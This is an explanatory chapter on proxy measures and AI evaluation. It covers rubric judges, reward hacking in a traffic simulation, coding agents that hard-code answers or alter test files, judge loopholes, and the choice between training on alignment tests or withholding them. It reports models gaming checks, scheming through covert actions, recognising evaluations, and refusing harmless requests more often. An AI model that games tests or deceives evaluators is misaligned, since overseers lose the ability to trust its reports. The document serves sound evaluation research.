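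The panel used the same rubric as the training judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues asked it to compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

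One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid. It is much easier to list facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it can be wrong or bloated. Longer answers met more criteria and also contained more false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to test whether the imbalance was the cause. The panel could also be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that does not validate their preferences between whole answers.

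Campbell and Fiske's criteria apply here. Replacing the judge but keeping the rubric can reveal errors in the judging. To find errors in the rubric, the developer has to score the answers without it.

### Correlation before and after optimisation

A careful developer checks a proxy before training on it by scoring a sample of outputs with both the proxy and a second measure of the goal, then calculating the correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why a high correlation offers limited protection. The sample comes from the starting policy, the rule the program used to choose its actions before training. Training replaces that policy, and the correlation may not hold for the new policy's outputs. They therefore define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised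 for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy did.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes. But when the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

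Blocked ramps are so rare in ordinary traffic that they barely affect the original correlation. If one occurs in every 10,000 recorded moments, a sample of 1,000 moments has a 90% chance of containing none.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly things can go. Let $r$ be the correlation under the starting policy, $\Delta P$ and $\Delta G$ the changes in average proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_G$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy. Then

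$$\frac{\Delta G}{\sigma_G} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the starting policy's. It is 1 if the new policy keeps to half of what the starting policy did, and 99 if it keeps to one hundredth. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations in the first case, and by more than about 6 in the second, before the theorem guarantees any real improvement. There is no guarantee if the new policy does things the starting policy never did.

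The theorem is a reason to penalise $\chi^2$ during training. With this penalty, the traffic policy reached a true reward of −1,150, about twice as good as the starting policy. However, that result used the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer would need a second measure to find that strength.

The accuracy of a judge model can mislead in the same way as a correlation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarded only by a judge model. Their second measure was a simple program that compared each final answer with the correct one. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the language model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge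 accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a curly bracket, so this flaw barely affected its accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of empty answer the model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In a batch of 256 answers, a kind that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards, while one produced 0.5% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns about one. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right prediction in only six. The researchers had to train the model to give empty answers occasionally before it exploited any, and three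 control runs without this training showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The correlation on the original sample shows only that the proxy was a reasonable starting point, so the developer can correct for this by repeating the comparison during training with outputs from the current model.

### Hidden tests, judges and file checks for code

A coding agent (a language model that can edit and run files) can pass a set of tests without solving the problem. For example, it can write the expected outputs into its program or change the tests. Passing tests is therefore an imperfect proxy for solving the problem, although it seems better than the proxies for chatbot answers because developers can run the program and check the result.

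In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared several ways of catching this. They gave three commercial agents from 2025 a set of 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten per problem. They also asked judge models to examine the finished programs, and checked whether the agents had altered the test files. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

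| Check | False alarms | Failures to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Of 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case | Three programs passed every test with a shortcut that is wrong in general |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 1% of acceptable programs | 16.7% of the cases that a person classed as cheating |
| File check | Gemini's agent deleted the test script several times after its program had passed, and the program was correct each time | Any cheating inside the program itself |

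Hidden tests use the most familiar method in machine learning, but they are a weak second measure because they resemble the visible tests. Both sets of tests came from the same collection, which covered the possible inputs poorly for some problems. Claude Code, for instance, sometimes wrote a program that solved small inputs properly and returned a fixed guess for large ones. Such a program will usually pass the hidden tests too if its guess is right for most large inputs in the collection. Hidden tests were better at catching cruder tricks, such as hard-coding answers. On problems with sound tests, no program that did this passed all the hidden tests.

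A judge model can recognise a shortcut by reading the program, whatever the tests contain. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the judge saw only the problem and the final program, so it couldn't detect altered files. The error rates are also uncertain. With only 12 cases of cheating, the true share that GPT-5 misses could be anywhere from about 2% to almost half. The figures also leave out any cheating that escaped all the checks, because the person reviewed only suspicious programs.

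Judges may do worse on more complex work. Gabor and colleagues report results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a judge on longer tasks, where GPT-5 had cheated in 2.3% of runs. METR found that the judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and the same miss rate of 16.7%. At these rates, 1,000 runs would contain 23 cases of cheating. The judge would flag 19 of them along with 45 honest runs, so fewer than one flag in three would be correct. A developer can use such flags to choose which runs a person should read, but the share of runs flagged is not a reliable estimate of the rate of cheating.

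Faulty tests made cheating far more common. Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The agents hard-coded answers in 22% to 44% of attempts on these problems, compared with 0% to 2.1% on the others. The rates are rough because there were so few problems, but the difference is large. When an honest solution can't score well, a high score is evidence that the program cheated.

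### Automatic tests against maintainers' review

A program can pass every test and still be unusable. A software project's maintainers also want readable code, documentation, and new tests for whatever a change adds. Their decision to accept a change is therefore a closer measure of the goal than a test result.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the results of automatic tests with human judgements of the same code. METR's staff reviewed one attempt by a coding agent at each task and judged whether the project could accept the change without substantial further work. They looked for faults such as missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. According to the forum post *METR Research Update*, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was. The study covered only 18 tasks from two projects, so any percentage from it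 has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points.

METR later published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written PRs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and would have accepted only about half.

The systems may still have been able to write acceptable changes. METR points out that each system had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. METR still considers such benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against reading a score as the share of real work that a model can do.

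OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench Verified tests also make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. A model's test score can therefore be both inflated by changes that maintainers would refuse and lowered by good changes that fail a bad test. These errors may partly cancel in the average, so a developer should compare the test result with the reviewers' verdict on each change. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reject work that others would accept. Including human-written changes that the project has already accepted, without telling reviewers which they are, shows how often reviewers reject such work.

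### Reading the two scores together

The developer should score the same outputs with both measures at regular intervals during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one such routine for models trained with rubrics. Every 20 training steps, the model answers a fixed set of questions that differ from its training questions. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each answer. The routine tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge counts as met but the stronger judge does not.

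| Proxy | Second measure | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model is improving | Continue, and read some outputs |
| Rises | Falls | The model is exploiting the proxy | Return to the checkpoint where the second measure was highest |
| Falls | Rises | The proxy fails to reward real improvement | Look for good outputs that the proxy scores low |
| Falls | Falls | Training has gone wrong | Look for programming errors or unstable settings |

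The third row is rarer than the second because training raises the proxy, but it occurs when a developer compares separate models. For example, the cow detector that relied on outlines did worse than the background detector on ordinary withheld photographs but far better on farms where the background didn't help identify cows.

Often the second measure changes by no more than its margin of error. If the proxy is still rising, the training is probably no longer achieving anything useful, as with the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. A developer who uses the second measure to pick the best of many checkpoints needs new questions for the final score.

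All these explanations assume that the second measure is sound. If it shares a flaw with the proxy, both scores can rise while the model gets no better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty judges, describes experiments that trained language models against judges that reason before scoring. The models learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge, and one model reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard. Using several reward models together has the same weakness if they all fail on the same answers.

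The second score can also fall when the model has improved, for example because experts dislike an unfamiliar layout or a hidden test contains a wrong answer. To find out which measure is wrong, the developer can take 40 questions on which the proxy score rose and the second score fell, and ask people who understand the goal to compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If they prefer the old answer in 30 of the 40, the proxy is almost certainly wrong on most of these questions, since a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. They should also read some answers that improved on both measures, because a flaw that both measures share will not make them disagree.

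## Withholding whole requirements and counting how many are needed

A second measure adds only one more check, but a goal such as driving safely, or detecting cows wherever the farmer puts a camera, involves far more requirements than a developer can list. The developer can, however, withhold some requirements, as with photographs, train a model on the others, and test whether a model that meets those also meets the withheld ones.

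*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a mathematical framework around this idea. The framework is called Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. A requirement in this framework consists of a loss, a distribution of cases, and a threshold, the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement for the cow detector might be an error rate of at most 10% on photographs of cows lying down, judged by the collars. Another might be the same limit on photographs taken in snow, judged by the labels.

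A probability distribution $T$ over all such requirements represents the goal. If $r_t(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on requirement $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the threshold, the developer wants to minimise the share of requirements that the model misses:

$$P_{t \sim T}\left(r_t(f) > \tau_t\right)$$

The thresholds prevent success on common cases from making up for failure on rare ones. Suppose 1% of a farm's photographs show a cow lying down. Detector A is wrong on 60% of these and 2% of the others, while detector B is wrong on 8% and 4%. A has the lower average error (2.6% against 4.0%), but only B has an error below 10% on both kinds of photograph. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. It can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

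### Estimating the gap to unseen requirements

For estimation, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the count of missed requirements with a squared shortfall, $s_t(r) = \max(r - \tau_t, 0)^2$, which changes smoothly with the loss. For $n$ training requirements, they define the "mis-alignment gap" as

$$G(f) = E_{t \sim T}\left[s_t(r_t(f))\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(r_i(f))$$

If a detector meets every training requirement but misses a tenth of all requirements by 0.2, the gap is $0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.004$. A small gap is a good result only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that fails those as badly as it fails the full set has a gap of zero.

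The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ fresh requirements, measure the loss on $k$ fresh examples of each, and average the squared shortfalls. The developer does the same for $N$ random picks from the training requirements, again with fresh examples, and subtracts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the result is within $e$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-d$ if

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/d)}{e^2} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{e} \right\rceil$$

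For an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this comes to 14,023 fresh requirements and about 561,000 examples.

The estimate is biased because chance can raise the measured shortfall on a requirement but can't take it below zero. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and the threshold is 50%, so the true shortfall is zero. With two examples, the model gets both wrong a quarter of the time. The measured shortfall is then 0.5, so the average squared shortfall is $0.25 \times 0.5^2 = 1/16$. With $k$ examples it is $1/(8k)$. For $k = 20$ that is about 0.006, which is more than the gap in the example above. Drawing more requirements reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The bias also may not cancel in the subtraction, since a model may be close to the threshold on fresh requirements and far below it on the training ones.

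More examples per requirement reduce the bias, but using them on every requirement is expensive. A multilevel estimator uses them on only a few. It begins with a rough score from one example on each of many requirements, then estimates how much the score would change with two examples instead of one, four instead of two, and so on. For each correction, the developer splits the examples for a requirement into halves with average losses $A$ and $B$ and calculates

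$$\Delta = s_t\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right) - \frac{s_t(A) + s_t(B)}{2}$$

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the two halves have error rates of 0.25 and 0. The halves give squared shortfalls of 0.0225 and 0, and all the examples together give 0.0006, so the correction is about −0.011. On average, the rough score plus all the corrections equals the score from the largest sample size, so the bias is as small as if every requirement had received that many examples. The corrections vary less as the samples grow, because the errors of the two halves largely cancel, so a few requirements are enough at the levels with the largest samples.

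With the multilevel estimator, halving $e$ multiplies the number of examples by about four, compared with eight for the simple estimator. But the constants in the proof are large. For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, they give about 4 million examples and a million fresh requirements, while the simple estimator needs 70,000 examples and 3,506 requirements. The multilevel estimator uses fewer examples only when $e$ is below about 0.0015. Much smaller numbers would probably be enough, but a developer who used them would lose the guarantee.

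In the worst case, any estimator needs about $1/e^2$ requirements to estimate the gap to within $e$. Suppose that a model either meets a requirement perfectly or fails it completely, that it meets all the training requirements, and that the developer knows the exact result for every requirement they draw. The gap is then the share of all requirements that the model fails. To estimate a share near 50% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 400 requirements, just as a pollster needs about 400 voters. Testing more examples of each requirement can't help, because the uncertainty comes from which requirements the developer drew.

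Most practical cases are easier than this. In the example with a gap of 0.004, an accuracy of 0.001 would be useful, and the simple estimator's theorem calls for 35 million fresh requirements to reach it. But the squared shortfall in that example is 0.04 for a tenth of the requirements and zero for the rest, so its standard deviation is only 0.012. If the developer measured each requirement precisely, about 550 requirements would be enough to shrink an ordinary 95% margin of error to 0.001.

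### A certificate from passing every requirement

Developers often need to show only that a model rarely fails badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a test for this that needs less data. The developer draws $n$ fresh requirements, measures the loss on $k$ examples of each, and accepts the model only if every measured loss is within its threshold.

Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model misses at most 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. If the threshold is a 10% error rate, a miss of more than 0.1 means an error rate above 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model still passes such a requirement on 35 examples with probability at most $\exp(-2 \times 35 \times 0.1^2) \approx 0.50$. If more than 5% of requirements are like this, the model has at least a 2.5% chance of failing each fresh requirement, so the chance that it passes all 120 is below 5%. The test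 takes $120 \times 35 = 4{,}200$ examples.

In general, for a share $e$, a margin $g$ and a tolerated rate of false acceptance $d$, the numbers are

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/d)}{e} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2g^2} \right\rceil$$

The number of withheld requirements needed grows with $1/e$ instead of $1/e^2$, because a single failure is enough to reject the model and the test doesn't have to estimate a failure rate.

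The theorem limits how often bad models pass, but it doesn't promise that good models will. Suppose that a detector's true error rate is 5% on every requirement, half the threshold of 10%. On 35 examples it passes each requirement about 90% of the time, so it has almost no chance of passing all 120. Even a detector with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about half the time. The same theorem covers other combinations of $n$ and $k$:

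| Examples per requirement | Requirements needed | Total examples | Chance that the detector with a 5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 331 | 3,310 | Almost none |
| 35 | 120 | 4,200 | Almost none |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 | 45% |
| 300 | 61 | 18,300 | 99% |

More examples per requirement make the test fairer to good models and reduce the number of requirements needed. If writing and checking a new requirement costs much more than collecting another photograph, the plan in the last row may well be the cheapest. However many examples the developer collects, the test needs at least 59 requirements, because a model that misses 5% of requirements would pass 58 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

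### When the certificate's assumptions fail

As with a final test set, the developer has to finalise the model before drawing the requirements, and draw new ones after any revision. Even then, if they test ten bad models, each on its own 120 requirements, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%.

The requirements must also be independent draws from $T$, but people and programs that write requirements tend to produce variations on a theme. Suppose the 120 requirements come in 12 families of ten, such as ten versions of "cows lying down" with different bedding, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average, $n$ requirements in families of size $m$ with correlation $\rho$ carry the information of

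$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{120}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 22$$

independent requirements. Writing more versions barely helps. With a hundred in each family, the 1,200 requirements would carry the information of about 24, whereas 120 requirements from 120 unrelated families would count in full.

The certificate weakens less than the average does, because one failure in a family is enough to reject the model, but it still becomes much weaker. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such families, a detector that misses 5% of requirements by more than 0.1 can pass all 120 about 25% of the time instead of less than 5%. The developer could then claim with 95% confidence only that the detector misses at most about 11% of requirements by more than 0.1. The developer should also keep each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, as with near-copies of photographs.

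The hardest assumption to check is that $T$ represents the goal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained first on insecure code, which made them misbehave in other ways too, and then on helpful, honest and harmless answers. With more of this later training, the models misbehaved less on a standard evaluation but still misbehaved when their instructions set up a coding context. Fresh requirements would not have revealed this, however many there were, if none included that context.

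The probabilities in $T$ also determine what "5% of requirements" means. If the farmer cares most about cows lying down because they are ill, but requirements about them make up only 3% of $T$, a detector can fail all of those requirements and still satisfy the certificate's claim. The developer should test such requirements separately instead of relying on a random draw to include them.

### What the theory leaves open

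The theorems above are for assessing a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose proxy-boosting, a way to train on many requirements. In each round, the developer trains a model with more weight on the requirements that earlier models missed. The final system picks one of these models at random for each task.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that if a single model could meet every requirement by a margin, and training works well enough in every round, the system's average loss will meet all the training requirements. But with 100 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 24,400 rounds. It also assumes that training succeeds under every weighting the procedure produces, which they don't know how to guarantee in practice.

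The theorem does not cover unseen requirements. They consider the main open question to be how many training requirements a developer needs before success is likely to carry over to unseen ones. They can answer it for a finite list of models whose exact losses are known, using the same reasoning that gives a safe margin for many models on one test set. For neural networks, the usual bounds are often too loose to be useful even for ordinary examples.

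They also leave open how to construct $T$. One suggestion is to have an AI system write the requirements from a description of the goal. If the system is fixed and makes its random choices independently for each requirement, the requirements will be independent draws, which hand-picked ones usually are not. But the system might miss the same things as the model it tests, and someone would have to check that the requirements are valid and decide how to weight them. A system that searched for the model's weak points would probably find more useful requirements, but their distribution would then depend on the model, so the theorems would no longer apply.

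### Experiments that withhold requirements

Several recent experiments help answer whether success carries over. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied constraints that a short program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 25 types of constraint from IFEval, a popular benchmark, and 29 new types, then tested it on 58 withheld types.

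The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on the withheld constraints. Some of what it learnt carried over, but it still did far worse on the withheld constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. They also designed the withheld constraints to be challenging, so the difference between the two scores reflects difficulty as well as overfitting.

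Leaving all constraints on length or on keywords out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on upper and lower case or on format made almost no difference. Training with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing with limits of 1 to 20 also lowered the score. But training on a range wider than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

The constraints did not represent everything users want. As the model improved at following them, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A test on more withheld constraints would not have shown this loss. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that their trained models tended to prioritise the constraint over the task. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark of the same kind, cites two projects in which training on rubric scores improved results on instruction-following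 benchmarks not used in training.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) withheld whole benchmarks. At Anthropic, they had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks, without seeing the test examples or knowing that another benchmark existed. Each method's score was a geometric mean across the known benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one, so a large gain on one benchmark could not make up for a lack of improvement on another. For all ten failures, the model trained with the best-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on the withheld benchmark.

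Training on several benchmarks seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model processes), the best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On a second prompt-injection benchmark it closed only 2.0%, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each team improved the model's score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

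This design fits the framework only in part. Chen and colleagues required each withheld benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. For deception, they withheld another test of lying under pressure but would not have used a test of lying on instruction. The results are therefore evidence that the methods work in new settings for a known failure, not that they prevent other failures. Even if the benchmarks were independent draws, passing all ten would show only that a method fails on at most 26% of such benchmarks, and a method had only to beat the untrained model to pass.

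In a larger run on all ten failures together, they added a requirement that the model must not refuse harmless requests more often than before. The highest-scoring model, at 48, failed this requirement, and the best model that met every requirement scored 22. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed the new requirement. Without it, the developer would have chosen a model that looked safer partly because it was less helpful.

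In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test at OpenAI. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed evaluations and significantly worse on three. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one of cheating on programming tasks.

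If the 53 evaluations were independent, three failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, but they probably aren't independent. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had a weak average correlation of about 0.1. If the effects of training were equally correlated, the 53 evaluations would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of the evaluations may depend on the same tendencies as the training, such as general honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since training on a few traits can improve many kinds of behaviour only if those behaviours have something in common. This overlap also makes a good average over these evaluations weaker evidence about requirements that don't depend on those tendencies.

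## Deciding which measures to train on and which to keep for testing

A developer with several measures of a goal has to decide which to train on. Training on a measure may improve the model, but it also makes a good score on that measure weaker evidence that the model meets the goal. Chen and colleagues, for example, held back one benchmark for each type of failure. Training on those benchmarks too might have given them better models, but it would have left them with no test of whether their methods worked in new settings.

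The choice is hardest when a model could pass a test without meeting the goal. Alignment is the standard example, because an aligned model pursues what its developers want even when no one is testing it, and a test can only measure how the model behaves during the test.

### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose some developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and a random idea from the list works 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. They keep the test out of training and apply it to each finished model. If the model fails, they discard it and train another one using a new random idea. In 1,000 such runs, they should expect these results:

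| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If $A$ means aligned and $M$ misaligned, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid pass)}{P(M \mid pass)} = \frac{P(pass \mid A)}{P(pass \mid M)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(M)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

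and odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones (here 9). $P(A)$ is the base rate, the chance that a run gives an aligned model before anyone applies the test. Since 18% of models pass, the developers need $1/0.18 \approx 5.6$ runs on average.

Now suppose the developers use the test in training and penalise the model whenever it fails. Suppose also that a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass while it stays misaligned. Training may then make that change in all 810 of the misaligned models that would have failed. If the 10 aligned models that would have failed also learn to pass, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, and a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

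The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training would respond to the penalty. The penalty might make some of the 810 models aligned. If it does this to a share $c$ of them and teaches the rest only to pass, the chance of alignment is

$$\frac{100 + 810c}{1000}$$

which reaches 50% when $c$ is about 0.49. Training against the test therefore has to correct about half of the models that would have failed before it does as well as retraining, although it needs only one run.

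The difference arises because discarding a model doesn't change the models that remain, so a pass is as good evidence as it was before. A surprise spelling test shows an employer which applicants can spell. If the employer sends them the word list a week earlier, nearly all of them will pass, including those who spell badly.

Real developers fall between these two cases. They use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next idea rather than picking at random, and they usually want the highest possible score, not just a pass. Reusing a test this way can lead to overfitting, though the overfitting was mild in the image benchmarks and Kaggle contests described earlier. Such reuse also optimises against the test much less strongly than a penalty that influences every parameter at every step of training.

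Withholding a test from training helps little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones (a likelihood ratio of 2), a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. If ten such tests had independent errors, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1,024, and a model that passed them all would have a 91% chance of being aligned. But if 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones passed each test, developers would need about 260 training runs on average to get a model that passed all ten.

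### When training on the measure gives better odds

The comparison above assumed that the penalty leaves the base rate at 10%. The main objection to it is that training on a measure can raise the base rate by more than it weakens the test. Both factors in Bayes' rule depend on how the developers train the model, so the comparison should be between the products:

| Use of the measure | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs |
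|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for testing | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Trained on, and still somewhat informative | 40% | 2 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Trained on, and now useless as a test | 40% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Trained on, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |

In the second row, the odds before the test are 40 to 60. A pass doubles them to 80 to 60, a chance of 57%. The number of runs assumes that 98% of aligned models and 49% of misaligned ones pass. In the third row, a pass adds no information, so the chance stays at 40%. At a base rate of 40%, a remaining ratio of 1.5 is enough to match the 50% in the first row.

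Training on the measure could raise the base rate if the measure is harder to cheat early in training than later. A weak model may be able to pass an honesty test only by answering honestly, while a more capable one may recognise the test and adapt to it. If early habits tend to last, training on the measure from the start could produce honest models more often, even if every finished model passes and the measure is therefore useless as a final test. Withholding the measure could also achieve less than the developers hope, because misaligned models may learn to pass it anyway if the training text describes similar tests or another part of the training objective rewards the same behaviour.

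It is also not enough to show that a small change to the parameters would turn a failing model into a passing one. The effect of a penalty depends on what the rest of the objective rewards. A one-point penalty will change little if the other parts favour the failing version by ten points, but if they favour neither version, it may be enough to make the model pass while staying misaligned. It also matters whether an equally small change would produce an aligned model, and whether the penalty favours that model over the misaligned one that passes.

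Developers can sometimes guarantee a property by design. For example, the developer of the cow detector can delete any file names that give away the label before training. Every detector will then pass a test for reliance on file names, so the test is no longer useful, but only because the problem is gone.

Training on a badly chosen measure can make a model that passes the test less likely to be aligned than one chosen without testing. Suppose the developers reward models for admitting few mistakes. A mostly honest model with small faults will do worse on this measure than one that never admits anything. If 40% of models are aligned, and 60% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones pass after this training, only 31% of the models that pass are aligned, so the developers would do better to keep the first model they train and ignore the test.

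Some practical evidence supports training on measures of safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company wrote evaluations based on failures it had seen in use, and that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. This is the company's own account, without figures, and the company introduced new monitoring at the same time.

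OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two language models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, well beyond those used in training. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the trained models also stated more explicitly in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests, and the low rates alone don't show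 whether a model has become more honest or better at recognising an evaluation.

### Limited budgets and what failures teach

The average of 5.6 runs assumes that the developers can keep retraining. At \$50 million a run, that would cost about \$280 million. If they can afford only three runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes. They should then release nothing, because a model that failed has only about a 1% chance of being aligned, but a company that has spent \$150 million may release one anyway. If it always does so when all three fail, the released model is aligned 23% of the time overall.

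A developer who will release a model whatever happens would therefore prefer the third row of the table, with its 40% chance from one run. Retraining does better only with a budget of at least eight runs. With a budget of one run, the test can't affect which model the developer releases, so only the base rate matters. Keeping the measure back would still provide a warning, but it has no value if the developer is going to ignore it.

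Treating the runs as independent is also optimistic. The ideas on the list probably come from people who read the same papers and make the same assumptions, and many runs may differ only in a few settings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none of them work. The average base rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if alignment is hard, the developers will eventually get a misaligned model that passes by luck, since one in ten does. If they always continue until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned is

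$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.18$$

where 0.9 is the share of passing models that are aligned if half the ideas work. The chance has dropped from 50% to 18%, although the test is as accurate as before.

The developers can detect this from the failures. Five failures in a row happen about 3% of the time if half the ideas work, since half of all models then pass, and 59% of the time if none work. Five failures therefore lower the probability that half the ideas work from 20% to 1.3%, and a sixth model that passes has less than a 6% chance of being aligned. Reporting only that the released model passed the test leaves out the most important information, so the developers should publish the number of failed runs with the result.

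The developers also learn from failures which ideas to drop. Suppose the list has ten ideas, one of which always works and nine of which never do. If the developers pick at random each time, including ideas that have already failed, the usual 50% of the models that pass are aligned. If they drop each idea once it has failed, this rises to 61%, with a 4% chance that they get through the whole list without a pass.

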